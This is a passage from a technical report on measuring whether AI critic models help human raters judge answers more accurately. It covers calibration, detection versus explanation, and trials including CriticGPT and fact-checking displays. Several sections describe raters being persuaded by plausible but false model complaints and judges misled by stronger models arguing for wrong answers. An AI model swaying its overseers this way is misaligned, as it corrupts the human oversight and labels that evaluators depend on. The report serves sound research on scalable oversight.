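They then used the model's rating if its confidence was above 0.62. Otherwise they used the majority vote of ordinary raters, who had judged the sentence without AI assistance. For example, if 33 outputs remain for a sentence and 20 of them rate it accurate, the confidence is 0.61, so they would use the raters' vote. If 21 rated it accurate, the confidence would be 0.64, and they would use the model's rating.

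The results below include a middle row calculated by subtraction:

| Model's confidence | Sentences | Model right | Human majority right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 or lower | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| Above 0.62 | 1,638 | 92.4% | 82.2% |
| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

Human raters were worse than the model overall but better on the sentences where its confidence was low. Sending them those 280 sentences raised the combined accuracy to 89.3%. The gain is the share of sentences sent to people times their advantage on those sentences:

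(280 / 1,918) × (71.3 − 60.5) = 1.6 percentage points

Calibration alone does not guarantee such a gain, because people might do as badly as the model on the low-confidence sentences. But the model's accuracy was 32 points lower on those sentences than on the high-confidence ones, while the human majority's was only 11 points lower.

Jain and colleagues describe the confidence as fairly well calibrated, based on a plot of accuracy at different confidence levels. The low-confidence group supports this, since its average confidence must lie between 50% and 62% and the model was right 60.5% of the time. But with about 33 outputs per sentence, a confidence near 60% has a standard error of about 8.5 points, so many sentences fall on one side of the threshold or the other by chance.

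They also chose the threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, which probably overstates the gain somewhat. But a range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the model alone, so the improvement did not depend on this exact choice. In a later round, when the raters had more practice, the same threshold gave a combined accuracy of 90.3%.

Agreement between samples can't reveal a mistake the model makes every time. If a misleading web page leads the model to the same wrong verdict in all 33 outputs, the model's confidence is 100% and no person sees the sentence. Evaluators still need to check a sample of high-confidence verdicts. By the figures above, about 125 of the model's 1,638 verdicts that were kept were wrong, compared with about 111 of the 280 that would have gone to a person.

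Routing uses the model's confidence without showing it to raters, so it avoids the over-reliance that appeared when raters saw its verdict and confidence together.

### When errors become rarer

A critic that is calibrated on one set of answers can be badly overconfident on another, even if it judges the evidence equally well. Suppose half the answers in a test are wrong, and complaints made with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. The evidence behind such a complaint raises the odds that the answer is wrong from 1:1 to 9:1, a factor of 9.

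Now suppose the critic reviews a set of answers in which only 5% are wrong. The initial odds that an answer is wrong are 1 to 19, and evidence of the same strength raises them to 9 to 19. The chance that the complaint is right is then 9 / (9 + 19), or about 32%. If the critic is still 90% confident, it is overconfident by about 58 percentage points.

The same calculation gives the correct confidence for other cases:

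| Confidence where half the answers are wrong | Correct value where a fifth are wrong | Correct value where a twentieth are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 5% |
| 70% | 37% | 11% |
| 90% | 69% | 32% |
| 99% | 96% | 84% |

The order of the complaints stays the same, so a rater can still start with the most confident ones. But a rule such as "check everything above 50%" would now send many false complaints to raters.

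Such shifts are common because evaluators and developers often choose how many errors a dataset contains. For tasks with programmed checkers, Saunders and colleagues trained the critiqueability score on examples in which exactly half the answers were wrong. Labellers found flaws in more than 85% of the weakest models' summaries, but in fewer than 70% of the strongest models' summaries. A score of 90% that is calibrated where 85% of answers are flawed should fall to about 79% where 70% are flawed.

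Evaluators can correct for the shift if they know both error rates:

new odds = old odds × (new odds of a wrong answer / old odds of a wrong answer)

They can estimate the new error rate by having experts check a random sample of answers. But the correction assumes that the evidence is equally strong in both settings. When a better model makes fewer errors, the remaining errors may be subtler and harder to tell from correct answers. The correct confidence would then be lower than 32%. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* cites research in which models' assessments of their own answers were less well calibrated on complex or unfamiliar tasks.

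### Telling that an answer is flawed without naming the flaw

A high critiqueability score doesn't mean that the critic can explain what is wrong. Saunders and colleagues measured the difference between the two abilities by using each to choose between answers:

1. The model writes two answers to the same question.
2. To test detection, they keep the answer with the lower critiqueability score.
3. To test explanation, the model writes a critique of each answer, and a person or a programmed checker judges the critiques. They keep the answer with the less serious valid criticism.
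4. They compare the quality of the answers kept by the two methods. If detection selects better answers, there is a positive gap between detecting and explaining.

Suppose half of the model's answers are correct. Both answers are correct in 25% of pairs, both are wrong in 25%, and only one is correct in the other 50%, the mixed pairs. A perfect selector would choose a correct answer 75% of the time. If detection picks the correct answer in 80% of the mixed pairs, it achieves 25% + 0.8 × 50% = 65%. If the critic names a real flaw in the wrong answer in only 40% of the mixed pairs, and the choice is otherwise a coin toss, explanation succeeds in 70% of them and achieves 25% + 0.7 × 50% = 60%, which is 5 percentage points lower than detection.

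Having the detector choose between two answers to the same question avoids the problem with changing error rates, because only the order of the two scores matters. It also prevents the detector from doing well just by identifying hard questions.

Detection selected better answers than explanation did on summaries and on the logic task 3-SAT. Explanation did better on addition, on the reading-comprehension task RACE and, according to the paper's appendix, on alphabetizing. On summaries, the gap between the two was about the same for small and large models. On most of the tasks with programmed checkers, it may have narrowed as models grew, but on RACE it widened.

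A negative gap doesn't show that a model can explain more flaws than it can detect, because a person or a program rejects invalid critiques in the explanation test. The model can propose a flaw it considers unlikely and benefit if the checker confirms it. Saunders and colleagues suspect that the negative gaps would disappear if the model had to judge its own critiques with its helpfulness score, but they did not test this on those tasks.

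A positive gap is also ambiguous. On summaries, the detector might predict a flaw without finding one, by recognising the writing style of a labeller whose answers are often poor. Some of the gap also comes from testing only one critique per answer. When people could review eight critiques of each summary, selecting by explanation gave better answers, though it still seemed to do worse than selecting by detection.

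McAleese and colleagues used their classifiers for edited code to study the same gap, between the flaws a model can detect and the flaws its critiques point out. The classifiers' scores did not predict the critics' success especially well. The critics succeeded 54% of the time where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, so they often named bugs in code that the classifier had rated as sound.

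This comparison favours the critics because it covers only cases in which the classifier failed. McAleese and colleagues do not report how often the classifier detected a bug that the critics missed, so the result doesn't show which is better overall. They tentatively concluded that training a classifier does not bring out everything a model knows about an answer's flaws.

A developer who used such a classifier to choose which critiques raters see would therefore hide some correct ones. If raters saw only complaints about answers with a high score, they would not see the critic's correct complaints about bugs in code the classifier rated as sound. To estimate how many correct complaints the filter removes, evaluators have to check a sample of the complaints it rejects.

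## Do raters judge more accurately with the critic than without it?

Evaluators take answers whose right verdicts they know, randomly assign raters to judge them with or without the critic's output, and compare how often each group is right. Both groups should judge the same answers with the same tools and time limit, since easier answers or extra time could otherwise explain a difference. No rater should judge the same answer under both conditions, because they would remember it.

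If a share w of the answers is wrong, a group's accuracy is

accuracy = w × (share of wrong answers rejected) + (1 − w) × (share of clean answers accepted)

A critic can raise the share of wrong answers that raters reject and also lower the share of clean ones they accept. Suppose a critic flags 80% of the wrong answers and 40% of the clean ones. Some raters reject every answer it flags, while others check the complaints first. With invented numbers, the results might be:

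| | Wrong answers rejected | Clean answers accepted | Accuracy if half are wrong | Accuracy if a tenth are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters without the critic | 50% | 90% | 70% | 86% |
| Raters who accept every complaint | 80% | 60% | 70% | 62% |
| Raters who check complaints | 75% | 90% | 82.5% | 88.5% |

Raters who accept every complaint from the critic catch 30 more of every 100 wrong answers than raters without it, but they also reject 30 more of every 100 correct ones. Their overall accuracy is no better when half the answers are wrong, and 24 percentage points lower when a tenth are. A trial that uses only wrong answers can't measure this harm.

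### Summaries with a deliberate flaw

Saunders and colleagues tested their critic on summaries of one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. The texts were roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words long. For each question, the trial used three summaries: one by the model, one by a person doing the task honestly, and one that the same person wrote to mislead. The misleading summary had to be clearly wrong, but in a way that takes readers a long time to notice, such as contradicting a detail buried in the text or leaving out something important. According to one misleading summary, soldiers came to take a woman's mother in the winter of 1990, but in the text they took her father.

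Six raters worked on each question. Each saw one of the three summaries, with or without the critic's help, and none had seen the text before. They had to list as many flaws as they could find, with no time limit, and rate the summary from 1 to 7. Raters with help saw up to eight model-written critiques, sorted by the model's helpfulness score, which they could also see. They could adopt a critique with one click and then edit it, but they edited only 15.3% of those they adopted.

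On the model's own summaries, raters found something to criticise 54% of the time without help and 78% of the time with it. Their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9. These results don't show whether the raters judged more accurately, since a rater who adopts a plausible but false critique also lists more flaws and may give a lower rating.

The misleading summaries provide better evidence, because their writers had put the intended flaw on record. The writers checked whether each rater had found that flaw and judged whether the rater's other complaints were valid:

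| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who found the intended flaw | 27% ± 5 | 45% ± 5 |
| Share of complaints that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid complaints per summary | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 0.96 ± 0.09 |
| Valid and novel complaints per summary | 0.18 ± 0.05 | 0.24 ± 0.06 |

Because the flaw was recorded in advance, a rater who named it had found a real error, however persuasive the critique was. If raters had mostly accepted whatever sounded convincing, the share of their complaints that were valid would probably have dropped, but it hardly changed.

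The paper's error bars show one standard error. If the margins in the table do too, the 18-point gain in finding the intended flaw has a 95% interval of about 4 to 32 points. The critic probably helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. The gain in novel complaints could be due to chance.

Raters made more complaints with the critic's help, and about the same share were valid, so the number of invalid complaints also rose. The figures imply about 0.23 invalid complaints per summary without help and 0.39 with it. If a summary has no flaws, an invalid complaint could lead to a wrong verdict. The trial can't show how often that happens, because all the misleading summaries were flawed and nobody had established which of the others had no flaws.

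The number of critiques also matters. In an earlier test, Saunders and colleagues compared showing four critiques with showing eight:

| | Average time | Complaints per answer |
|---|---|---|
| No critiques | 6.27 minutes | 0.74 |
| Four critiques | 5.82 minutes | 1.06 |
| Eight critiques | 6.26 minutes | 1.31 |

Eight critiques led to more complaints without taking longer than working alone. However, this comparison counts all complaints, whether or not they were valid.

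Before running the main trial, Saunders and colleagues tried to measure raters' accuracy directly. Raters compared answers with or without critiques, and the combined judgement of five unassisted people was treated as correct. Critiques written by people improved accuracy significantly, while the improvement from the model's critiques was small and not statistically significant. The researchers dropped this design because it needed too much labelling.

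That reference may also have understated the critic's benefit. If a critique helps a rater notice a real flaw that all five unassisted people missed, the rater's better verdict counts as a mistake. Using flaws that someone recorded beforehand as the reference avoids this problem.

### Developers reviewing code

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, ran a similar trial with 29 developers, who had an average of 11.4 years' programming experience. The researchers planted 48 issues in 12 small programs, from duplicated code to logic errors. In one program, for example, the conversion to hexadecimal used base 8 instead of base 16. The developers produced 72 reviews, divided equally among three conditions:

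- In the manual condition, they reviewed the program without help.
- In the automated condition, they started from a review by GPT-4 and could keep, change or delete its comments.
- In the ideal condition, they started from a review that correctly described every planted issue and contained nothing else. The researchers had written it and had GPT-4 rephrase it, but told the developers that it was automatically generated.

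Developers who started from GPT-4's reviews found a median of 50% of the planted issues, the same as developers without help, even though those reviews already contained 42% of the issues on average. If they had also found half of the issues GPT-4 missed, they would have reached 42% + 0.5 × 58% = 71%. The missed issues may have been harder than average, but Tufano and colleagues think that the automated reviews also influenced where people looked. Reviewers mostly stayed with the lines that GPT-4 had commented on. Across all programs, the assisted reviews covered 371 different lines, compared with 484 for the manual reviews.

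The assisted reviews still listed more issues in total, an average of 11.8 compared with 7.7 in the manual ones. A trial that only counted issues, without planting any, would have shown a clear benefit from the critic, even though it didn't help reviewers find more of the planted issues. Two other developers rated the severity of the issues from 1 to 3. The planted issues averaged 2.2, the additional ones that people found without help averaged 1.8, and GPT-4's additional ones averaged 1.6.

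Tufano and colleagues estimated how each condition changed the odds of finding a planted issue, but their result doesn't prove that the critic had no effect. The estimate for the automated condition was almost exactly zero, with a standard error of 0.351 on the log-odds scale, so the 95% interval runs from about half the odds to twice the odds. For an issue that reviewers find half the time without help, the chance of finding it with GPT-4's review could be from 33% to 66%. The statistical model also treats issues reviewed by the same person as independent, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

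In the ideal condition, reviewers usually reported all the planted issues. They didn't save time, because they still had to understand the comments and check them against the code. This condition doesn't test whether people can reject bad comments, because there were none, and a reviewer who kept every comment without reading it would have had a perfect score. In the automated condition, developers kept 89% of the issues GPT-4 raised on average, but the trial doesn't establish how many of those were real.

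### Contractors working with CriticGPT

McAleese and colleagues also pre-filled contractors' responses with CriticGPT's comments. The contractors edited these into final critiques, which other contractors then rated.

On both planted and natural bugs, contractors with CriticGPT wrote comprehensive critiques much more often than contractors without it. They also invented fewer problems than CriticGPT alone, though more than unassisted people. Their critiques weren't more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own, so their main contribution was to remove bad comments. Records of their edits fit this explanation, since they kept or deleted comments more often than they reworded them or added their own.

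Raters' overall preferences don't show that contractors using CriticGPT wrote better critiques than CriticGPT alone. On natural bugs, raters preferred critiques by contractors using CriticGPT over those by unassisted contractors 60.4% of the time, and they preferred CriticGPT's own critiques over the unassisted ones 62.8% of the time. Each rate has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so the two are statistically indistinguishable.

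These results measure the quality of critiques, and a better critique doesn't guarantee a more accurate judgment. All the code in both test sets had a known bug, so the experiment couldn't show whether contractors with CriticGPT were more likely to judge correct code to be wrong. McAleese and colleagues say they assume that catching more problems leads to better labels for training. They tested that assumption directly only in their experiment with competition programs.

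### Choosing between a passing and a failing program

In that experiment, contractors saw a passing and a failing solution to a difficult problem, along with a model-written critique of each. They had 20 minutes to decide which solution was correct, and they couldn't run the code. Because exactly one solution in each pair is correct, a contractor who guesses is right half the time, and one who rejects everything gains no advantage.

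The critiques did not significantly improve the contractors' accuracy. The plotted results show a small improvement, but it could be due to chance. Accuracy fell sharply on the harder problems, so there was plenty of room for a better critic to help.

McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic had too little computing power compared with the process that produced the solutions. To find problems hard enough to challenge the contractors, they had to sample many solutions from ChatGPT, but the critic produced only one critique of each solution and couldn't spot the bugs. It was an early model of GPT-4's size, without the search procedure that later made CriticGPT's critiques more comprehensive. The researchers didn't study whether much more computing power would help the critic.

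Two features of the task may also have made the critiques less useful. Contractors who can't run a program have to trace its behaviour by hand to check a complaint, which may take nearly as long as finding the bug themselves. Serious-sounding complaints about the correct solution can also cancel out the benefit of a good critique of the faulty one, because the contractor still has to work out which complaints are true.

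Even a critic that finds some of the bugs may have only a small effect on accuracy. Suppose contractors choose correctly 60% of the time without help, and the critic names the decisive bug in 20% of the pairs. If contractors always recognise that complaint as true, and false complaints never mislead them, their accuracy rises to

0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 60% = 68%

If they recognise it only half the time, accuracy rises to 64%. A gain that small is hard to detect without thousands of judgements, so the lack of a significant effect doesn't rule out a modest benefit. It does show that we can't infer better verdicts from better critiques on other tasks. The result also applies to a 2024 critic, and McAleese and colleagues expect that the same design could show a benefit with more capable ones.

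### Answers that raters had called "flawless"

The experiment on "flawless" ChatGPT training data used real answers, most unrelated to code. Reviewers who saw critiques substantially lowered the rating of 24% of the answers CriticGPT flagged, while second raters without critiques did so for 6% of "flawless" answers in general.

The comparison depends on what share of the answers the critic flagged, which McAleese and colleagues don't report. If the critic flagged 25 of every 100 answers, reviewers would have lowered the ratings of 6. Second raters working without a critic would also have lowered 6, but they would have had to read all 100 answers instead of 25. If the critic flagged 50 of every 100, reviewers would have lowered 12, twice as many as the second raters.

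Evaluators could separate the effect of the critic's text from its choice of answers by having two groups of raters review the same flagged answers, one with the critiques and one without. Suppose raters take points off 24% of the answers when they see the critiques and 15% when they don't. The critic would then have flagged worse answers than average, and its text would account for the 9-percentage-point difference between the groups.

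Those 9 points could still come from persuasion, because the experiment has no known verdicts. The reviewers decided whether the critique had found a serious problem after reading its argument. The result would be 24% if every lowered rating was justified, but also if 10% of the flagged answers had a serious flaw that the reviewers recognised and the reviewers believed false complaints about another 14%. The paper's abstract describes the result as hundreds of errors that the critics identified, which assumes that the reviewers were right.

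Evaluators can test for persuasion by giving the disputed answers to experts who haven't seen the critiques. They can also attach false but plausible complaints to clean answers and count how often reviewers lower the rating. If the rate is high, many of the lowered ratings may be mistakes. The result on "flawless" data is good evidence that a critic can direct people to answers worth a second look, but it doesn't establish how many of the critic's complaints were true.

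### A trial with known answers from 2025

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, measured verdicts directly. They recruited 192 people online to answer four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of the constructed language Lojban. Participants first answered alone, then questioned a language model and could change their answer. They knew that the model was usually right but sometimes wrong. The answers the model had given beforehand were right on exactly three of each person's four questions.

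Half of the participants also saw two model-written arguments before the conversation, one for each possible answer. Such arguments are not critiques, but an argument for one answer can serve as an objection to the other. The results were:

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Participants before talking to the model | 55% |
| With the conversation only | 69% |
| With the conversation and both arguments | 73% |
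| The model alone | 75% |

The model's help clearly improved participants' accuracy, but they would have done slightly better by always accepting its original answer. The same comparison matters for critics that give a verdict as well as complaints. If raters with the critic are less accurate than the critic's verdicts alone, their own judgement has added nothing overall, even though the critic has helped them. The fact-checking trials by Jain and colleagues, which varied what raters could see, also allow this comparison.

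Average accuracy also doesn't show how well participants did when the model was wrong. They were right 71% of the time overall, but in only 72 of the 192 cases (38%) where the model's original answer was wrong. Together, these figures imply about 82% accuracy when the model's original answer was right. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model changed its position during the conversation and supported the right answer, so participants didn't have to overrule it. In another 40, participants got the model to contradict itself, combined several of its answers to reach the right one, or did both.

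Participants who saw both arguments were significantly more accurate when the model was wrong, although Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis. The arguments also made participants less inclined to move towards the model's answer, which helps when the model is wrong but can hurt when it is right. Participants who saw the arguments answered correctly slightly more often, but their stated probabilities had a worse Brier score (0.376 compared with 0.329).

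In a second study, Recchia and colleagues had participants check long answers by GPT-4 with online research. One group also received GPT-4's guidance on how to check its claims, which is closer to what a critic does. They found no overall advantage from the guidance. After researching the answers, both groups were more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

Raters' prior knowledge can also affect the result. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed a trial in which Bowman and colleagues found that people using a model did better than either the people or the model alone. On factual questions, longer conversations with the model were associated with lower accuracy. Some participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. Such raters can beat the model without being able to judge its arguments, but their advantage shrinks as models learn what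 the raters know. A trial meant to test whether raters can use critiques should therefore include questions they can't answer from memory.

### Telling 69% from 73%

The 4-point difference between the two groups in the first study by Recchia and colleagues was not significant. Each group gave 384 answers, so the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −2 to +10 points if the answers are independent. The researchers had chosen the number of participants for a different comparison, between assisted people and the model alone.

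To plan a trial, evaluators can estimate how many ratings they need. For two groups of equal size with expected accuracies p₁ and p₂, the number per group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The formula gives:

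| Without the critic | With the critic | Independent ratings per group |
|---|---|---|
| 27% | 45% | about 110 |
| 69% | 79% | about 300 |
| 69% | 73% | about 2,000 |
| 69% | 71% | about 8,200 |

A trial with 384 ratings per group would detect a true improvement in rater accuracy from 69% to 73% only about 23% of the time, so a non-significant result is weak evidence that a critic is useless.

Ratings by the same person are rarely independent, since some raters are better than others. If each rater gives m ratings in only one condition, and results from the same rater have correlation ρ, the required number of ratings is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With four ratings per person and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.3, and the trial needs about 2,600 ratings from 655 people per group. With 40 ratings per person, it needs about 9,900 ratings from 247 people per group.

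Evaluators can have every rater judge some answers with the critic and others without it, so that differences in raters' general ability largely cancel out. But raters may learn from the critic which errors to look for, and so do better on later answers without its help. That would make the critic's benefit look smaller than it is.

Answers also vary in difficulty, from those with errors any rater would notice to those with errors that neither raters nor the critic can find. Giving both groups the same answers prevents one group from getting an easier set. Recchia and colleagues planned to account for differences among participants and questions with statistical models that estimate a separate effect for each one. Some of these models did not produce reliable estimates, so the researchers also reported simpler models without those effects.

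Even when both groups rate the same answers, the measured improvement depends on which answers were chosen, because the critic may help a lot on one answer and mislead raters on another. Suppose its effect on accuracy varies between answers with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. With 20 answers, the standard error of the average effect from this variation alone is 20/√20, or about 4.5 points. That is larger than the 4-point improvement, even if 100 people in each group rate every answer. With 400 answers, the standard error from this source falls to 1 point.

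## Can a critic's own scores predict its effect on raters?

A critic's recall, precision and calibration are not enough to predict its effect on raters, because the effect also depends on how raters react when the critic is right and when it is wrong. Developers would like to rely on these scores because trials with raters are slow and expensive, but they can learn how raters react only by observing them.

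### The break-even share

If a critic is right about a share q of the answers, then by definition

assisted accuracy = q × (rater accuracy when the critic is right) + (1 − q) × (rater accuracy when the critic is wrong)

Evaluators can split the verdicts of unassisted raters in the same way, according to whether the critic is right about each answer. Comparing the two groups gives a gain, the points that raters add where the critic is right, and a harm, the points that they lose where it is wrong:

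change in accuracy = q × gain − (1 − q) × harm

The critic therefore helps overall only if q is above

break-even share = harm / (gain + harm)

If raters' accuracy rises by 15 points when the critic is right and falls by 20 when it is wrong, the critic has to be right more than 57% of the time (20/35) to help overall. Accuracy rises by 4.5 points if the critic is right on 70% of answers and falls by 2.5 if it is right on half.

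A critic that gives no verdict can still be right or wrong about an answer. It is right if it names a real error in a flawed answer or raises no objection to a clean one. Raters may react differently to each of the four possible outcomes, as in this invented example, where 200 of 1,000 answers are flawed and the critic has 70% recall and a 15% false-alarm rate.

| What the critic does | Answers | Raters right without it | Raters right with it | Change in right verdicts |
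|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names a real error | 140 | 50% | 80% | +42 |
| Misses an error | 60 | 40% | 30% | −6 |
| Objects to a clean answer | 120 | 90% | 65% | −30 |
| Stays silent on a clean answer | 680 | 90% | 95% | +34 |

Raters give 40 more right verdicts with the critic than without it, a gain of 4 percentage points. If the critic's false-alarm rate doubled to 30% and raters reacted the same way, the gain would be only 4 verdicts. Testing the critic alone gives the answer counts in the second column, but not the raters' reactions.

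Knowing how often people follow the advice isn't enough either. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right 66.7% of the time and that people follow 66.7% of the time. People can reach 100% accuracy if they override it only when it is wrong, but they reach 33.3% if they override it only when it is right.

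*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) captures this difference with two measures: how often people who were wrong at first switch to correct advice, and how often people who were right at first keep their answer despite wrong advice. Suppose raters working alone correctly judge 70% of the answers where the critic is right and 60% of those where it is wrong. A gain of 15 points then means they accept half of the corrections they need (15 of 30). A harm of 20 points means they give up a third of their correct verdicts when the critic contradicts them (20 of 60).

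A developer who wants to predict a new critic's effect has to assume that raters will react to it as they did to the old one, but they may not. Recchia and colleagues cite an experiment by Khan and colleagues in which a model argued for one answer to a question. Judges agreed with stronger models more often and so accepted more wrong answers, which made the judges less accurate as the models got stronger.

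### One model, nine displays

The fact-checking trials by Jain and colleagues show how much a single model's help and harm to raters can vary. Nine groups of raters each saw a different selection from the model's output, and a tenth worked without help. These were separate groups, averaging 72 people each. The main comparison covers the 280 sentences on which the model had low confidence and was right only 60.5% of the time.

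| What raters saw | Accuracy when the model was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the model | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% follows from the other figures in its row. Jain and colleagues give the unassisted accuracy as 69.3% in a chart caption and 67.3% in their appendix. The appendix figure fits the weighted average of the two parts, which is 0.605 × 71.3 + 0.395 × 61.5 = 67.4%.

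Raters who saw the model's reasoning and verdicts gained about 15 points when it was right and lost about 16 when it was wrong. The model therefore had to be right about 53% of the time for the gains to offset the losses. It was right only slightly more often than that, and the overall improvement of 2.5 points was not statistically significant.

Raters who saw only the evidence (search results and quotations) gained 8 points when the model was right. They also did slightly better when it was wrong, though that difference could be due to chance. Jain and colleagues suggest this could happen because they sorted sentences by whether the model's verdict was right, and the quotations behind a wrong verdict may still be accurate and useful.

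Evidence was the only one of the nine displays that significantly improved overall accuracy (p = 0.023). This is weaker support than the same p-value from a single test, because testing nine displays makes it more likely that at least one will appear to help by chance. The usual correction for nine comparisons would require a p-value below about 0.006.

When the model was wrong, showing raters its verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning did significant harm, while the harm from showing the verdict alone was not significant. Showing two outputs that argued for opposite verdicts neither helped raters when the model was right nor hurt them when it was wrong. The same was true of search results without selected quotations. Raters may have ignored both. All nine displays made raters slower, and search results alone slowed them most.

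The best display also seems to depend on q, the share of cases where the model is right. If the gains and harms stayed the same as q changed, evidence would change accuracy by 8.0q + 2.5(1 − q) points, and the display with reasoning and verdicts would change it by 14.7q − 16.5(1 − q). Evidence would then be the better display until q reached about 74%, after which reasoning and verdicts would be better despite doing more harm each time the model is wrong. Consistent with this, Jain and colleagues found that some other displays worked better than evidence on sentences where the model was more confident. The crossover point is uncertain, because raters may also find those sentences easier and so have less to gain.

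Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were correct. With the bonus, raters who saw the evidence were right 72.4% of the time and unassisted raters 68.9%, a difference that was no longer significant. The bonus did not reduce over-reliance on the model's reasoning and verdicts.

### The same model with more practised raters

Jain and colleagues later ran a third wave of trials with the same pool of raters, who now had more fact-checking experience. Their individual accuracy without assistance was 82.7% on all 1,918 sentences, up from 75.1% in the first wave, and 74.1% on the 280 low-confidence sentences, up from 67.3% in the second wave.

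Evidence no longer made a significant difference. Raters who saw everything, including verdicts and confidence, judged 70.0% of the low-confidence sentences correctly, significantly less than the 74.1% that raters without help judged correctly. The model and the sentences were the same as before, so no score of the model alone could have predicted the change.

When raters are more accurate, the model has fewer of their mistakes to correct and more of their correct verdicts to overturn. In the second wave, the display with reasoning and verdicts corrected about 51% of raters' mistakes when the model was right, and turned about 27% of their correct verdicts into mistakes when it was wrong. If raters still reacted the same way but their own accuracy had risen by 6.8 points in both cases, the gain where the model was right would shrink from 15 to 11 points, and the harm where it was wrong would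 grow from 16 to 18. The overall effect would change from an improvement of 2.4 points to a loss of about half a point. Greater skill can therefore explain why the assistance stopped helping, but probably not the whole loss of 4 points among raters who also saw the model's confidence.

In the study's best result, the combined accuracy of raters and model was 91.3% when raters had evidence for the low-confidence sentences, compared with 89.3% when they had no help. But Jain and colleagues collected the assisted ratings later and let people from earlier trials take part again, and they acknowledge that practice may have contributed to the assisted raters' high accuracy. In the third wave, which compared raters at the same stage, the combined accuracy was 90.5% with evidence and 90.3% without it.

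A developer who relies on an old trial therefore has to check at least whether raters' unassisted accuracy has changed. The developer can do this by testing a small group of raters without the critic, which costs much less than repeating the whole trial.

### Errors that raters would have missed

Even if raters accept every correct complaint, the critic with the higher recall may help them less, because recall also counts errors that they would have found alone. Suppose 100 answers each contain one error, and raters find 60 of the errors without help. Two invented critics review the same answers:

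| | Critic H | Critic K |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80% | 60% |
| Errors found that raters also find alone | 55 | 25 |
| Errors found that raters miss alone | 25 | 35 |
| Errors that raters find with the critic's help | 85 | 95 |

Critic K has lower recall than critic H but helps raters more. Added recall is the share of the errors raters miss that a critic finds. It is 88% for K (35 of 40) and 63% for H (25 of 40).

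Recall alone only limits how many errors a critic can add to those raters find. Critic H, which finds 80 of these 100 errors, must find at least 20 of the 40 that raters miss, and may find all 40. Critic K, which finds 60, may find anywhere from none to all of the 40. If the errors a critic finds were unrelated to those raters find, H would add 32 errors and K 24, so ranking the critics by recall would be correct. But critics and raters may well find the same errors easy, or they may be good at finding different ones.

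In practice, some raters find an error and others miss it. Evaluators can measure added recall by first giving the answers to an unassisted group and recording the share hᵢ of raters who find each error i. If cᵢ is 1 when the critic names the error and 0 when it doesn't, the expected benefit over N errors is

added finds per error = (1 / N) × Σ cᵢ × (1 − hᵢ)

An error that 90% of raters find without the critic adds at most 0.1 to the sum, and one that only 10% find adds up to 0.9. The sum is an upper limit unless raters also recognise the complaints as correct. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* argues that an AI's accuracy affects a team's performance only in cases where the person is likely to rely on the AI, so making a critic more accurate on complaints that raters dismiss doesn't help them.

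The number of critiques that raters adopt can also overstate a critic's contribution. In the main trial by Saunders and colleagues, some of the model's critiques replaced work that raters would have done themselves. Assisted raters adopted about as many critiques as unassisted raters found flaws, and these critiques made up most of the assisted raters' lists, so assisted raters found fewer flaws of their own than unassisted raters did.

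Studies of X-ray screening have measured added finds directly. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms that earlier readers had judged to show no cancer. In 31 of these cases, the woman was diagnosed with cancer before her next screening. A program marked suspicious places on the images, with these results:

| | Program alone | Radiologists without it | Radiologists with it |
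|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer cases identified | 51.6% | 32.2% | 42.1% |
| Cases without cancer flagged | 82.0% | 16.9% | 23.9% |

The program's false-alarm rate was 82%, yet the radiologists' rate rose by only 7 percentage points, because they dismissed most of the false marks. They also failed to act on some of the correct marks, so they identified fewer cancers than the program had marked. A prediction based only on the program's scores would have greatly overestimated the harm and somewhat overestimated the benefit.

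Even 7 points can matter when cancers are rare. If 1 in 100 women had a cancer of this kind, the program would cause about 70 unnecessary recalls for each additional cancer found. A mark on an image is quicker to dismiss than a persuasive paragraph, so raters may reject a language model's false complaints less often.

### Do people do better with a more accurate assistant?

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) compared a model's accuracy on its own with the accuracy of people using it. The study used 396 multiple-choice questions about mathematics, physics and moral judgements from MMLU, a widely used test of language models. Participants from one pool answered some questions alone and others after a conversation with either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b, assigned at random.

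Working alone, GPT-4o was on average 25 percentage points more accurate than Llama. When people used the models, the difference shrank to 9 points if they could consult the model immediately, and to 5 if they first had to answer by themselves. The conversations suggest two reasons. People described the questions less completely than the test did, which made the models' task harder. They also sometimes noticed the models' mistakes, and Llama made more of them.

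Chang and colleagues also found that, across individual questions, the correlation between a model's accuracy and how much it improved people's answers was only 0.26 or 0.27, depending on whether people had to answer first. The correlation with people's final accuracy was higher, at about 0.45. If people using a model had been exactly as accurate as the model alone, sampling noise would have lowered the correlation only to between 0.88 and 0.94, so noise explains little of the gap between 0.45 and a perfect correlation. Noise may explain more of the low correlation with improvement, because improvement is the difference between two uncertain figures.

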